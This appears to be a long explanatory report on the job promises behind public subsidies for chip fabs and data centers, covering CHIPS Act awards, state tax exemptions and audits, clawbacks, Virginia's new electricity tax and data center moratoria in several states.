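Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026, later than planned. Its plan to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands required a federal environmental review, and the county government also blamed the delay on shortages of labor and supplies. Micron has promised about 9,000 permanent jobs there, spread over two decades and several fabs. Together, Micron and Intel have promised about 12,000 permanent jobs at two sites that won't open before 2030.

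Samsung announced its Taylor fab in 2021 and expected it to create more than 2,000 permanent jobs and start production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full production to 2025, and industry media reported that it was pressing the government to pay out CHIPS money faster. When Samsung reached a preliminary agreement with Commerce in April 2024, officials expected production in 2026. The fab's prospects improved in July 2025, when Samsung won a $16.5 billion order that Elon Musk said was for Tesla chips to be made in Taylor.

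A fab that opens four years late can still employ people for decades, but the history of these projects suggests that a grant has limited influence over when the jobs arrive. TSMC and Intel both had large awards, yet TSMC sped up its project while Intel delayed its own, mostly because of demand from their customers.

### The government becomes an Intel shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for 9.9 percent of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's award for fabs, and the rest came from a separate program to secure advanced chips for national security. Under the original award, Intel had to meet construction and production milestones at six projects to be paid. The new agreement removed the milestones Intel hadn't yet met.

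According to GAO, each project now counts as complete once Intel has spent the full amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considered all six projects complete on the day it changed the agreement. One of them is the Ohio fab, which may not open until 2030. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

Taxpayers may benefit from the exchange, because the government can sell its shares at a profit if Intel recovers, which it couldn't do with an ordinary grant. But the new terms are weaker for employment. The old award gave Intel a reason to finish particular fabs in particular states. As a shareholder, the government gains when Intel becomes more valuable, and Intel might increase its value by canceling an unprofitable fab or cutting staff. The agreement does discourage Intel from selling its manufacturing business, because the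 government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in that business falls below 51 percent.

### Too many jobs for the available workers

The chip industry has promised new jobs while warning that it can't fill many of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has projected that 67,000 of the new chip jobs between 2023 and 2030, or 58 percent, would go unfilled. That implies about 115,000 new jobs and enough workers to fill about 48,000 of them.

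Both claims can be accurate, because a company can plan a position and find no qualified applicant. But the promised jobs help justify subsidies for fabs, and the projected shortage helps justify money for training. A forecast that counts all 115,000 jobs as a benefit to workers has the same flaw as an input-output model.

In 2023, TSMC said it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install equipment at its first Arizona fab. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, but a council of local construction unions objected. They reached an agreement that December, under which TSMC reportedly supported a training program and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

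The CHIPS Act limited recipients' expansion in China and required them to invest in their workers. They had to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage and make plans for training. A company that wanted more than $150 million also needed a plan to give its plant and construction workers access to childcare, which could help it recruit women. Chodorow-Reich thinks such requirements probably contributed to the delays in awards.

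Workforce programs received less than 1 percent of the direct funding awarded by July 2025, or $296 million across 13 companies. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out only $11.2 million of it, to four companies, for activities such as apprenticeships. Since January 2025 Commerce has also changed the workforce terms for nine companies. The amendments gave companies more freedom to move money between activities and removed requirements to provide childcare, according to GAO.

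### Magdeburg and Kumamoto

Germany offered Intel a larger subsidy than Ohio did. In 2022 Intel announced a fab complex in Magdeburg with 3,000 permanent jobs. The German government later agreed to contribute nearly €10 billion, or about €3.3 million per promised job, to an investment of more than €30 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and canceled it in July 2025, before Germany had paid the subsidy. Magdeburg had by then spent three years preparing for the complex.

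TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, went much better. The company completed it in 2024, about two years after construction began, with a large subsidy from the Japanese government. Its partners in the project, Sony and the car parts maker Denso, also wanted the chips, so TSMC had customers before the fab was built. Local authorities and schools set up programs to train workers. TSMC has since started a more advanced fab next door and expects the two to employ more than 3,400 people.

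The two projects differ in technology as well as customers. Kumamoto's first fab makes older types of chips with well-established methods, while Intel planned to make some of the most advanced chips in the world at Magdeburg. TSMC was also thriving at a time when Intel was cutting thousands of jobs. Germany offered Intel a generous subsidy, but Intel still needed enough buyers to keep 3,000 people at work, and the subsidy couldn't provide them.

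## What the agreements guarantee and who checks

Germany lost none of the subsidy it had promised for Magdeburg, because Intel canceled the fabs before the government had paid. In the United States, by contrast, a data center company usually stops paying tax on its equipment as soon as the state certifies the project, and then has years to create the required jobs. If it doesn't create them, the public gets its money back only if the contract or statute requires repayment and an official checks.

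### What a job clause says

A typical job clause sets a required number of permanent jobs, minimum pay, a deadline and a penalty. Texas and Washington State put theirs in the laws that created their sales tax exemptions. The Texas terms below come from The Texas Tribune's *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (2026). The Washington terms cover three urban counties around Seattle, and the pay test is in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 82.08.9861* (2023).

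| | Texas, over 100,000 sq ft | Texas, over 250,000 sq ft | Washington, urban counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 20 | 40 | 35, or 3 per 20,000 sq ft of new server space |
| Minimum pay | 120% of the area's median | 120% of the area's median | 125% of the county's income per head |
| Time allowed | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Penalty | Repay the tax | Repay the tax | Repay the tax |

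Texas requires far fewer jobs from data centers than the industry publicly claims. At a hearing in July 2026, the Data Center Coalition cited a PwC study to tell Texas senators that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in the state. Texas had certified 138 data centers by then. Even if all of them were in the larger category, the law would require only 5,520 jobs in total. The two figures aren't directly comparable because PwC counts a much wider industry, but the state can enforce only the jobs required by law.

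The pay test keeps a company from meeting its target with poorly paid jobs. The benchmark determines how strict the test is. Income per head is a county's total income, including investment income, divided by the number of residents, including children. 125 percent of that figure can be more than a technician earns in a county with many rich investors, but it may be easy to beat in a poor farming county.

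Counting contractors' workers can make a company's own hiring look larger than it is. Under Washington's law, guards and maintenance workers at the site count toward the target even if another firm employs them, as long as their jobs meet the other requirements. These are real jobs, but a resident who hears that a company must create 35 jobs will probably picture 35 people on its payroll.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2655* (2026), which has not become law, would allow broad counting of jobs at data centers in the Spokane area. The owner of a colocation center could count its tenants' new employees toward its target. Each tenant could also count a share of the owner's employees and contractors, so a single guard could help several companies meet their targets. A center that was previously ineligible could count existing jobs as new ones.

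Jobs moved from another site are harder to catch. The bill measures the net increase in employment at the data center, not across the company or the state. A company could cut a technician's job in Seattle, add a similar one in Spokane and report a gain of one job. Texas law excludes jobs moved from another county in the state, but not jobs moved within the same county.

A clawback is a term that makes a company repay a subsidy if it breaks its promises. In Washington State, a data center that doesn't meet its job target within six years immediately owes all the tax it avoided, according to a summary by the state legislature. The Spokane bill would instead scale the repayment to the length of the breach and let officials grant exceptions for events such as a recession or a pandemic. A company that saved $20 million over ten years and missed the target in one of them would owe $2 million,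 whether it was one job short or 35. The smaller penalty may be easier to enforce, since officials could hesitate to demand $20 million from a local employer over one missing job.

A clawback also works only if the company that owes the money can pay it, and developers often sign through a subsidiary with few assets. With a performance bond, an insurer or bank promises to pay if the company doesn't. Georgia can require a bond of up to $20 million. At the state's 4 percent sales tax, a company buying $1 billion of servers saves $40 million, so the largest bond would cover half of what it might owe.

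### Texas cities and counties

Local agreements in Texas guarantee even fewer jobs per project than the state does. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026), a Texas Tribune investigation, found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, about 14 per center, and roughly half of them had no job terms.

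That works out to more than $2 million of forgone property tax per guaranteed job, but one contract accounts for over half of the money. In 2022, according to Planetizen's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), lawyers for a company called Wurldwide, LLC told El Paso officials that the company would build elsewhere without a large tax break. Wurldwide turned out to be Meta. Local officials agreed to forgo 80 percent of the property tax for 35 years in return for 50 permanent jobs. They valued the tax break at $550 million at the time.

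The contract therefore cost $11 million per guaranteed job, or about $314,000 for each year of each job. Meta has since raised its planned investment from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion but still guarantees only 50 jobs. The tax break will grow with the investment. El Paso expects to collect $16.7 million a year from Meta. If that is the 20 percent the city keeps, the city is giving up about $67 million a year, and the total would pass $550 million in a little over eight years.

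Fort Worth expects to rebate at least $271 million to Meta over 20 years, under a deal Meta signed as Winner, LLC. Meta's two projects make up about $820 million of the reported total. The other agreements look cheaper partly because many local governments left out financial details the state requires them to report.

The Tribune worked from contracts that the state comptroller, Texas's chief tax official, collects from local governments. The comptroller doesn't mark which ones are for data centers, so a contract with an unfamiliar shell company is easy to miss, and the 53 agreements are probably an undercount. The Texas Tribune (2026) also describes companies using nondisclosure agreements to stop local officials from sharing what they know about a project. In El Paso, these agreements kept the negotiations off public meeting agendas. In June 2026, years after the city council had signed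 the deal, hundreds of residents came to a meeting where it considered backing out.

The 34 centers may employ more than the guaranteed 465 people. The companies told local governments they expected to create many hundreds more permanent jobs, and a company has good reason to promise less than it expects to deliver. But if a city publicizes the expected number when the agreement guarantees only the lower one, the city bears the risk that the additional jobs won't be created.

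Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants Texas to end state and local tax breaks, acknowledges that local governments rely on them to gain leverage over projects. It would prefer that the legislature give counties more authority. Without that authority, a county that gives up its abatement may lose some influence over a project.

### Stargate in Abilene

The largest job claim for Stargate, President Trump's figure of 100,000, was for the venture across the whole country, so Abilene could not enforce it through a local contract. Oracle's count of 8,000 construction workers at the Abilene site covers work already done, so it isn't a promise either.

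The state's exemption requires much less. A single-occupant data center of one million square feet, the size of the facility that *The Wall Street Journal* described at the site, would have to create 40 permanent jobs if it claimed the exemption. That is less than half of the 100 or so people the newspaper said would run the facility. If the Tribune's count includes Abilene, the local agreements there guarantee at most about 415 jobs, the total for all agreements outside El Paso.

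### The Texas audits

Texas senators learned at the July hearing that the comptroller's office had audited only 20 of the 138 certified centers and found six of those 20 in breach. At least four had failed to create the required jobs. One had built too little floor space, and another reported that its required power agreement had fallen through.

Six failures out of 20 is a high rate for such low thresholds, but the rate may be different for the other 118 centers. The comptroller's office hasn't said how it chose which centers to audit, and most of the 118 have not yet reached their five-year deadline. Gainey (2026) reports in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* that some of the 20 audits were still under way, so the true failure rate among those centers could be higher.

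Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators that a company's inability to justify even 20 jobs "tells you how little employment is really stemming from this". The failures suggest that a data center of 100,000 square feet can run with fewer than 20 well-paid permanent workers. They also suggest that the clause has some force, since a company that misses its target has to repay the tax. The state ordered one company that gave up its certification to repay nearly $5.6 million, which is the 6.25 percent state tax on about $90 million of purchases.

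The same companies often invest far more than they promise. Reynolds said that nine projects had to invest a combined $2.7 billion to qualify but invested more than $9.1 billion. The extra investment increases the forgone tax without raising the number of jobs owed, though it may be good for Texas. In 2013 the state expected the exemption to cost $14.6 million in its first two-year budget. The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) give a projection of $3.3 billion for 2028–29.

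Reynolds's office expects to certify about ten more data centers a month. To keep its backlog from growing, it would eventually have to finish around 120 audits a year, six times as many as it has done so far. This is more urgent because companies certify their own plans and start saving tax at once, but face an audit only years later. By then, a company that has missed its target may already have spent the money.

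### Washington's 53 jobs

Washington State extended its rural data center exemption to the urban counties of King, Pierce and Snohomish in 2022. Auditors for the state's legislative audit committee, JLARC (separate from the Virginia commission with the same initials), reviewed the urban exemption in July 2026. In *2026 tax preference review*, Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026) estimate that the exemption saved companies $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. The companies reported adding 53 permanent jobs and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs.

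Companies used the exemption only to refurbish existing data centers, not to build new ones. The Legislature has since limited it to new construction, which makes future use even less likely. The auditors recommend letting it expire.

The auditors recommended keeping five of the seven tax breaks they reviewed that year, according to *Overview* (Chen, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). One of the five is for work on large private airplanes owned by people from other states. The auditors thought this work might stop without the tax break. Eric Whitaker told the committee in December 2026 that companies would probably have invested in data centers without the exemption. If he is right, the exemption created few or none of the 53 jobs.

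At the December 2 hearing, the committee's chair, Representative Gerry Pollet, divided this year's forgone revenue of $14.6 million by 53 jobs and got about $275,000 per job, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). The article describes this as the cost over four years, but it covers only one. Dividing the four-year total of $42.4 million by 53 gives $800,000 per job. That is nearly 19 times Georgia's $42,600, but Georgia's figure is for a single year and includes construction workers and jobs at other businesses.

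Pollet noted that the state's revenue department had not verified the companies' job reports. It may not need to for some time, because companies have six years from certification to meet the job target. A company certified when the exemption began in 2022 has until 2028, the year the exemption expires, and the state can't demand repayment for missing jobs before then.

The Legislature also made the exemption difficult to judge. JLARC's *2026 tax preference performance reviews* lists creating family-wage jobs in data centers as one of the exemption's stated objectives. But the Legislature told the auditors to measure investment, tax collections, and construction and trade jobs, not permanent jobs in the data centers. Whitaker told the committee that legislators need more comprehensive criteria for tax breaks like this one.

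Governor Bob Ferguson had already gone further than the auditors. On November 30, two days before the hearing, he said his next budget would end the state's last tax exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026). His plan would also prohibit state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects, Robinson reports. The Legislature would have to approve the plan.

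The urban audit is weaker evidence for ending the rural exemption, because many companies did build data centers in rural Washington. JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016) recommended continuing that exemption. Quincy, a small farming city in the center of the state, has about 900 direct data center jobs, according to a Washington Department of Revenue workgroup report (2025). Those jobs matter much more there than 53 jobs do in greater Seattle. But cheap hydroelectric power may have attracted many of the data centers, so the jobs don't prove that the exemption worked.

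### Switch in Michigan and Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2015 Switch, a colocation company from Nevada, said it would create 1,000 jobs at a data center campus near Grand Rapids, Michigan. The state quickly exempted data center equipment from sales tax. The law set targets of 400 jobs by 2022 and 1,000 by 2026 for the data center industry as a whole, so a company could miss its own public promise without breaking the law. Switch reportedly employed only a few dozen people at the site in 2022. When Michigan created an exemption for larger data centers in 2024, it required each one to create 30 jobs.

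Wisconsin negotiated a stronger contract with Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. In 2017 Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion in a display-screen factory and employ 13,000 people. The state offered about $3 billion, or roughly $230,000 per promised job, mostly as tax credits that it would pay only after Foxconn had hired and invested. Foxconn missed the contract's minimum of 260 jobs for 2018. By the state's count it also missed the minimum of 520 for 2019, and it received no credits for either year.

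In 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a much smaller contract, with up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs. The state had avoided most of the loss by paying for results instead of paying first and trying to recover the money later. But the village of Mount Pleasant and Racine County had borrowed heavily to buy land and build roads and water lines for a factory that Foxconn never built as promised. Their one useful protection was Foxconn's guarantee to pay property tax as though its site were worth at least $1.4 billion.

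Microsoft later bought land in the same area for data centers. It says the first will employ about 500 people and a second will bring the total to around 800. That is a large permanent staff for data centers, but only 6 percent of the jobs Foxconn originally promised. The roads and utilities that Mount Pleasant built for Foxconn probably helped attract Microsoft, so the public spending wasn't all wasted. But Microsoft's jobs shouldn't be credited to the Foxconn subsidy, because neither Foxconn nor the state had planned them.

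### What the public can find out

Residents can't compare the jobs a company promised with the jobs it created unless a government publishes both. Good Jobs First, which campaigns against these subsidies, found that no state publishes both for data centers. It also found that 14 states don't report how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists these states, which include large data center markets such as Iowa, Indiana and North Carolina.

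Good Jobs First has an interest in making the programs look bad, but anyone can check whether a state has published a number. The group also makes a more debatable legal claim, that most of these states are violating the rules of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets financial reporting standards for states and cities. The board's rule on tax abatements covers reductions that a government grants through an agreement with a particular taxpayer. A state could reply that an exemption open to every qualifying buyer isn't such an agreement. That reply is weaker if each company has to sign a commitment on jobs and investment to qualify.

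Virginia already has the legal power to publish some of the missing information. VEDP's *Virginia Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the agency may publish each operator's job creation and investment range every year, in a format developed in consultation with the operators. If it also published the number of jobs each operator agreed to create, residents could compare the jobs created with the jobs promised. In a watchdog report covered by WYDaily (2025), Good Jobs First recommends that states also name every recipient and disclose wages, ownership and other subsidies for the same project.

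### Investment and taxes as the real purchase

Companies and many local officials answer that permanent jobs are the wrong test, because the deals bring investment and a larger tax base. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said that data centers contributed $4.5 billion in state and local taxes in Texas in 2024, more than half of it to local governments. Some officials told the Tribune that data centers are among their biggest taxpayers even after the tax breaks.

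Quincy is good evidence for this view. Data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of its property tax, and the city has used the money for public amenities and infrastructure, according to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments. Quincy's property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of value in 2006 to about 88 cents in 2025, so homeowners can benefit from the data centers even if no one in their household works at one.

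The National Taxpayers Union adds that job pledges are an odd condition for a tax exemption. Except for Nevada, states that exempt manufacturers' machinery don't require promises of jobs or investment in return. The group argues that large data centers can often meet the requirements easily, so the pledges mostly create compliance costs. The Texas audits show that some smaller centers have more trouble meeting them. But a requirement of 40 jobs is unlikely to change how many people a hyperscale campus hires if it needs 100 to operate.

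The argument from tax revenue is strongest when the government keeps most of the tax. El Paso is giving up 80 percent of it for 35 years. Diorio's $4.5 billion is a total for the whole industry, including centers that would have come to Texas without a tax break. It therefore doesn't show what the exemption earned the state. State Senator Phil King pointed out at the hearing that residents eventually have to make up the revenue that an exempt industry doesn't pay.

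If a city wants a data center for its tax base, it can put a minimum tax payment in the contract, as Wisconsin's local governments did with Foxconn. Such a clause is much easier to enforce than a job target because the city only has to check whether the company paid its tax bill. With a job target, the city has to decide whether a contractor's guard counts as an employee or whether a technician moved from another site.

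## How job promises affect where data centers are built

Before a company asks a state for a tax break, it has usually ruled out most of the country for other reasons. It can then get governments at the few workable sites left to bid against each other. Job promises therefore probably affect where data centers go less than they affect what governments pay to get them. They can still determine whether a state allows construction, as they did in Maine in 2026.

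### Power first, tax breaks last

Justice and Shepherd describe a company's search for a data center site as a process of elimination. The company drops regions prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes. It looks for land that already has roads, water, sewers and utility lines, and it works out how much fiber it would have to install. It also prefers sites near highways, railroads, airports or ports, which make equipment cheaper to ship.

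The price and availability of electricity matter far more than any of these. Developers measure the cost of a data center per megawatt rather than per square foot, the measure they use for most commercial buildings. Washington, Texas, Virginia, North Carolina and Oregon have many data centers and some of the cheapest power in the country.

Companies usually consider subsidies only in the last phase of choosing a site, when they have a short list. This helps explain why so few owners in the Mortenson survey ranked incentives first, even though companies pursue them aggressively. Brookings estimates that state incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties. Getting power a year sooner may easily be worth more than that to a company.

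The number of jobs hardly affects where a company builds. A center with 50 permanent staff doesn't need a large local workforce, and a requirement to create 25 jobs adds little to the cost of a $250 million project. The length of a tax break seems to matter more. Industry representatives told Justice and Shepherd that expiration dates are among the most influential features of tax break laws, because a company may spend decades filling a campus with equipment. By a 2022 count, 26 states offered incentives lasting at least ten years, and 11 of those had no end date.

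### Why states still bid

Even a state that doubts the value of subsidies can have a good reason to offer one. Suppose two states are on the short list for a data center that would be worth $10 million a year to its host. A tax break would cost the host $4 million of that. If only one state offers the break, it gets the project. If both offer it, or neither does, the company chooses on other grounds and each state has an even chance. Their average gains, in millions of dollars a year, are:

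| | State B offers nothing | State B offers the break |
|---|---|---|
| **State A offers nothing** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| **State A offers the break** | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 3 |

State A does better by offering the break whatever State B does. It can expect $6 million a year instead of $5 million if B offers nothing, and $3 million instead of nothing if B offers the break too. B is in the same position, so both states offer it and each can expect $3 million a year, although each could have expected $5 million if neither had. The company builds one data center either way, but it keeps an extra $4 million a year when both states offer the break. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

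If the tax break cost as much as $6 million, a state would prefer to offer nothing as long as the other state did the same, because it could expect $5 million by holding back and only $4 million by bidding. But it would still bid if it expected the other state to, because $2 million is better than nothing. States in this position could benefit from agreeing not to compete, if they trusted each other to keep the agreement.

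An inflated job forecast makes overbidding more likely. If a project is worth $10 million a year to a state but legislators believe it is worth $20 million, a tax break of $12 million a year looks like an $8 million gain when it is actually a $2 million loss. The state with the most exaggerated forecast is the most willing to outbid the others.

The table assumes that the two sites are equally good. If State A has much better power and the company would go there anyway, the tax break costs A $4 million and gains it nothing. Justice and Shepherd estimate that about 70 percent of Georgia's data center activity would have come without the exemption, but legislators can't tell which projects those are. If a project would bring the state $10 million without the break and $6 million with it, the state should offer the break when it thinks the chance of losing the project by refusing is above 40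 percent, which gives the company a reason to appear undecided.

### The bidding so far

In 2009, Apple seemed undecided about where to build, and its expressed interest in Virginia led North Carolina to pass the tax incentive described earlier. Partly because it lost the project, Virginia then exempted computer equipment from its own sales tax to look more competitive to other companies. The exemption later became one of the most expensive tax breaks in the country.

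States have also competed by asking for less. Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states lowered the eligibility requirements for their data center incentives. Tennessee has since cut its minimum investment from $250 million to about $100 million. Georgia eased its terms for small counties in 2022 but asked for slightly more jobs in large ones:

| County population | Jobs, before → after | Minimum investment, before → after |
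|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 20 → 5 | $100 million → $25 million |
| 30,000–50,000 | 20 → 10 | $150 million → $75 million |
| Over 50,000 | 20 → 25 | $250 million → $250 million |

The job requirement in the smallest counties fell from 20 to 5, and the minimum investment fell by the same proportion. These counties still get at least one job for every $5 million of required investment, so the main effect was to let smaller projects qualify. But a company that builds a $1 billion campus in one of these counties also benefits, because it now has to create only 5 jobs instead of 20.

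The apparent purpose was to steer data centers toward less developed counties. Justice and Shepherd give the example of Madison County, which has just under 30,000 people. A data center there would have to create five jobs paying at least $775 a week, or about $200,000 a year in total. Some of that pay might go to people from elsewhere. Research on incentives for distressed areas finds that residents often lack the skills new employers want.

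By December 2025, Georgia had 63 data centers operating, 35 under construction and 249 announced, and most were still in five counties in greater Atlanta. The lower thresholds may have attracted a few rural projects, but they haven't outweighed Atlanta's advantages in power, fiber and construction workers.

In 2024 Georgia's legislators passed a bill to pause new tax exemptions for data centers and raise the pay standard for qualifying jobs from 110 percent of the county's average wage to at least 150 percent, but the governor vetoed it. Florida tightened its terms in 2025 by limiting its exemption to centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing load. The state generally doesn't require jobs in return, and the largest centers tend to employ the fewest people per megawatt, so its legislators were probably more interested in investment than in jobs.

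Local governments also bid against each other. Some in Virginia have lowered their property tax rates on data center equipment to stay competitive. This is costly for a local government that wants a data center mainly for the property tax revenue.

### Who argues for the jobs

Developers, technology companies, chambers of commerce, electric utilities and labor unions oppose state legislators' proposals to pause construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nation's First State Data Center Moratorium Vetoed by Maine Governor*. Most of these groups have a direct interest in the building phase. That phase provides the construction trades with most of the work in any forecast, along with apprenticeships like those at the Virginia electricians' union. A chamber of commerce represents businesses that could supply the project, and a utility gains a very large customer.

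A union electrician can move from one county's data center to the next, so a steady supply of projects may provide a career. The people who live next to the site don't get that benefit. A union and a neighborhood group can therefore disagree about a data center's value even if both are right about the number of jobs.

At a town hall in Manassas, Virginia, in June 2026, residents complained about noise, air pollution, water use and the data center industry's influence over local officials. About 200 people attended, and some wanted a ban on new construction or limits on nondisclosure agreements (Aton, 2026, *‘Read the damn room’*). A promise of permanent jobs, whether 50 or 500, doesn't address any of these complaints.

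Other opponents dispute the economic benefits. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported a pause in New York, said that data centers threaten jobs and offer working people limited benefits. The employment studies provide some support for the claim of limited benefits, at least outside cities, but they don't show that counties with data centers lose jobs overall.

Many local officials, including the mayors of Altoona and De Soto, now cite tax revenue instead of jobs. That argument is less persuasive to residents who care more about noise and water than about their tax rate.

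Council members also have to think about reelection. Candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for data center projects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Losing candidates aren't reliable judges of why they lost, but other politicians may take their explanations seriously. Officials may now lose votes by supporting a project, even if it lets them announce new jobs.

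### Virginia keeps its exemption and taxes electricity

In February 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the sales tax exemption in 2027, eight years early. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it, which left the two chambers' budgets more than $1 billion apart, according to Cardinal News (2026). Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the dispute was mostly within one party.

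The exemption was by then worth nearly $2 billion a year. A company can qualify by investing $150 million and creating 50 jobs, or $70 million and 10 jobs in economically distressed areas. Governor Abigail Spanberger's press secretary defended it partly by saying that breaking existing contracts would risk thousands of Virginia jobs.

That claim is plausible, and much more modest than the industry's usual figure of 74,000 jobs. If the exemption accounts for even 10 percent of those jobs, repeal would put about 7,400 at risk. But most of them would be construction jobs at future data centers. A company is unlikely to abandon a finished building with a working power connection just to avoid sales tax on its next servers, although it might replace servers less often or expand somewhere else.

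Senator Louise Lucas, chair of the Senate finance committee, led the campaign against the exemption. She argued that trillion-dollar companies should pay their fair share, and that her party would suffer if it defended them against public opinion. The legislature adjourned in March without a budget, and a special session also failed to produce one (Potomac Local News, *Data Center Dispute Stalls Virginia Budget Talks*, 2026).

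The two sides were still far apart in June. The House dropped its earlier offer to make the exemption conditional on environmental standards and instead proposed a commission to study the issue. Spanberger endorsed the plan. The Senate responded by proposing a fee on pollution from data centers' on-site generators, which it estimated would raise as much as $1.7 billion over two years. If the two sides hadn't agreed by June 30, Virginia could have faced the first government shutdown in its history.

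Negotiators agreed on June 19 to keep the exemption but charge data centers a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity they use. The legislature passed the budget on June 22, 23–16 in the Senate and 71–22 in the House. It approved Spanberger's amendments a week later, and she signed the budget on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The tax took effect on July 1 and covers both the power data centers buy and the power they generate.

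A 100-megawatt center running at full load all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $9.6 million in tax. The state can keep at most $600 million a year from the whole industry and must refund anything above that in proportion to what each company paid. The industry reaches the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, equivalent to 6,200 megawatts running continuously. Beyond that point, new data centers change each company's share of the tax but don't increase the state's revenue from it.

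Even at the cap, the new electricity tax recovers only about 30 percent of the yearly cost of the sales tax exemption. A company filling a new building with servers saves a lot of sales tax, while one running older servers pays the electricity tax and gets little from the exemption until it replaces them. The electricity tax does not depend on how many people a center employs.

Lobbyists on both sides were unhappy. Clean Virginia, which advocates for renewable energy, said that a capped, two-year tax fell far short of offsetting the exemption. The Data Center Coalition said the deal would discourage job creation and that Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". Its complaint has some merit, because companies that had planned around the exemption now face a large unexpected cost. According to Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption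 Tax*, the tax expires on June 30, 2028, so they also don't know what will replace it.

The industry had previously protected its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to move elsewhere. Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, attributes the Senate's confidence to the restrictions that other states were considering. Washington, for example, was about to end its exemption for replacement servers. In the two-state game, this is like State B withdrawing its offer, so the company can no longer use that offer to get a tax break from State A.

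The budget also ordered new noise rules, criteria for identifying areas short of cooling water, data collection on the centers' energy and water use, and a legislative review of the exemption. In November, after the deal, JLARC's staff reported that the exemption had saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The activity it attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

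This is less than half of the 48 cents JLARC estimated earlier, when it credited the exemption with attracting every center that used it. Much of the drop may come from a lower estimate of the share of centers that would not have been built in the state without the exemption. The new figure also excludes local taxes, which make up most of the revenue in VEDP's calculation. It is therefore a stronger reason to end the exemption for the state than for a county whose budget depends on data centers.

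### Pausing tax breaks and pausing construction

A data center "moratorium" can mean a halt to new tax breaks or to new permits. Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on tax exemptions, according to the National Taxpayers Union. A company can still build in Ohio under such a halt but has to pay the tax.

The Ohio Chamber's figures don't show that halting the exemptions would be a mistake. Its study found that data centers had generated about $2.10 in state and local taxes for every dollar of tax breaks, but that ratio counts taxes from all data center activity, as though none of the centers would have come without the incentives. If the ratio is right and every dollar of tax breaks counts as lost revenue, the incentives break even when about 48 percent of the activity (1 ÷ 2.10) came because of them, a figure known as the but-for share. If the only loss is the tax on centers that would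 have come anyway, the break-even share falls to about 32 percent. At that share, each dollar of tax breaks loses 68 cents on those centers and brings in about 67 cents in taxes from the rest. Georgia's estimated share of 30 percent is below both figures, so if Ohio's share is similar, the exemptions lose money even on the Chamber's ratio.

Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Maine has no statewide moratorium, although some reports from that month describe the bill as about to become law.

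Mills said she supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in Jay. The town had struggled since the mill closed, and she wanted the jobs. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had also asked for a veto. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, replied that protecting one project could have serious consequences for the electric grid and everyone who pays for it.

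A data center probably can't replace most of the jobs at a large mill, but 50 permanent jobs matter more in a town that has lost its main employer than in suburban Virginia. The promise of jobs was enough to keep data center construction legal in Maine, but the state still repealed its tax incentives for data centers.

New York has a moratorium. Its legislature passed a bill on June 4 to pause state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 instead of acting on the bill, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. The order pauses state environmental permits for a year, King (2026) reports in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*. Data Center Watch puts the order's threshold at more than 50 megawatts, so the order allows a 30-megawatt project that the bill would have stopped.

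Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources as reasons for the pause. She also had less reason than Mills to worry about scaring companies away, since large electricity users, including data centers, were seeking more than 12,000 megawatts of grid connections in New York. A developer who has already found land and power there may prefer waiting a year to starting again elsewhere.

By June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Municipalities have adopted most of the restrictions now on the books. A single town's moratorium probably has little effect on total employment, because the company can move to the next site on its list. The construction work, tax revenue and noise then go to another town.

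### Companies that offer to pay the tax

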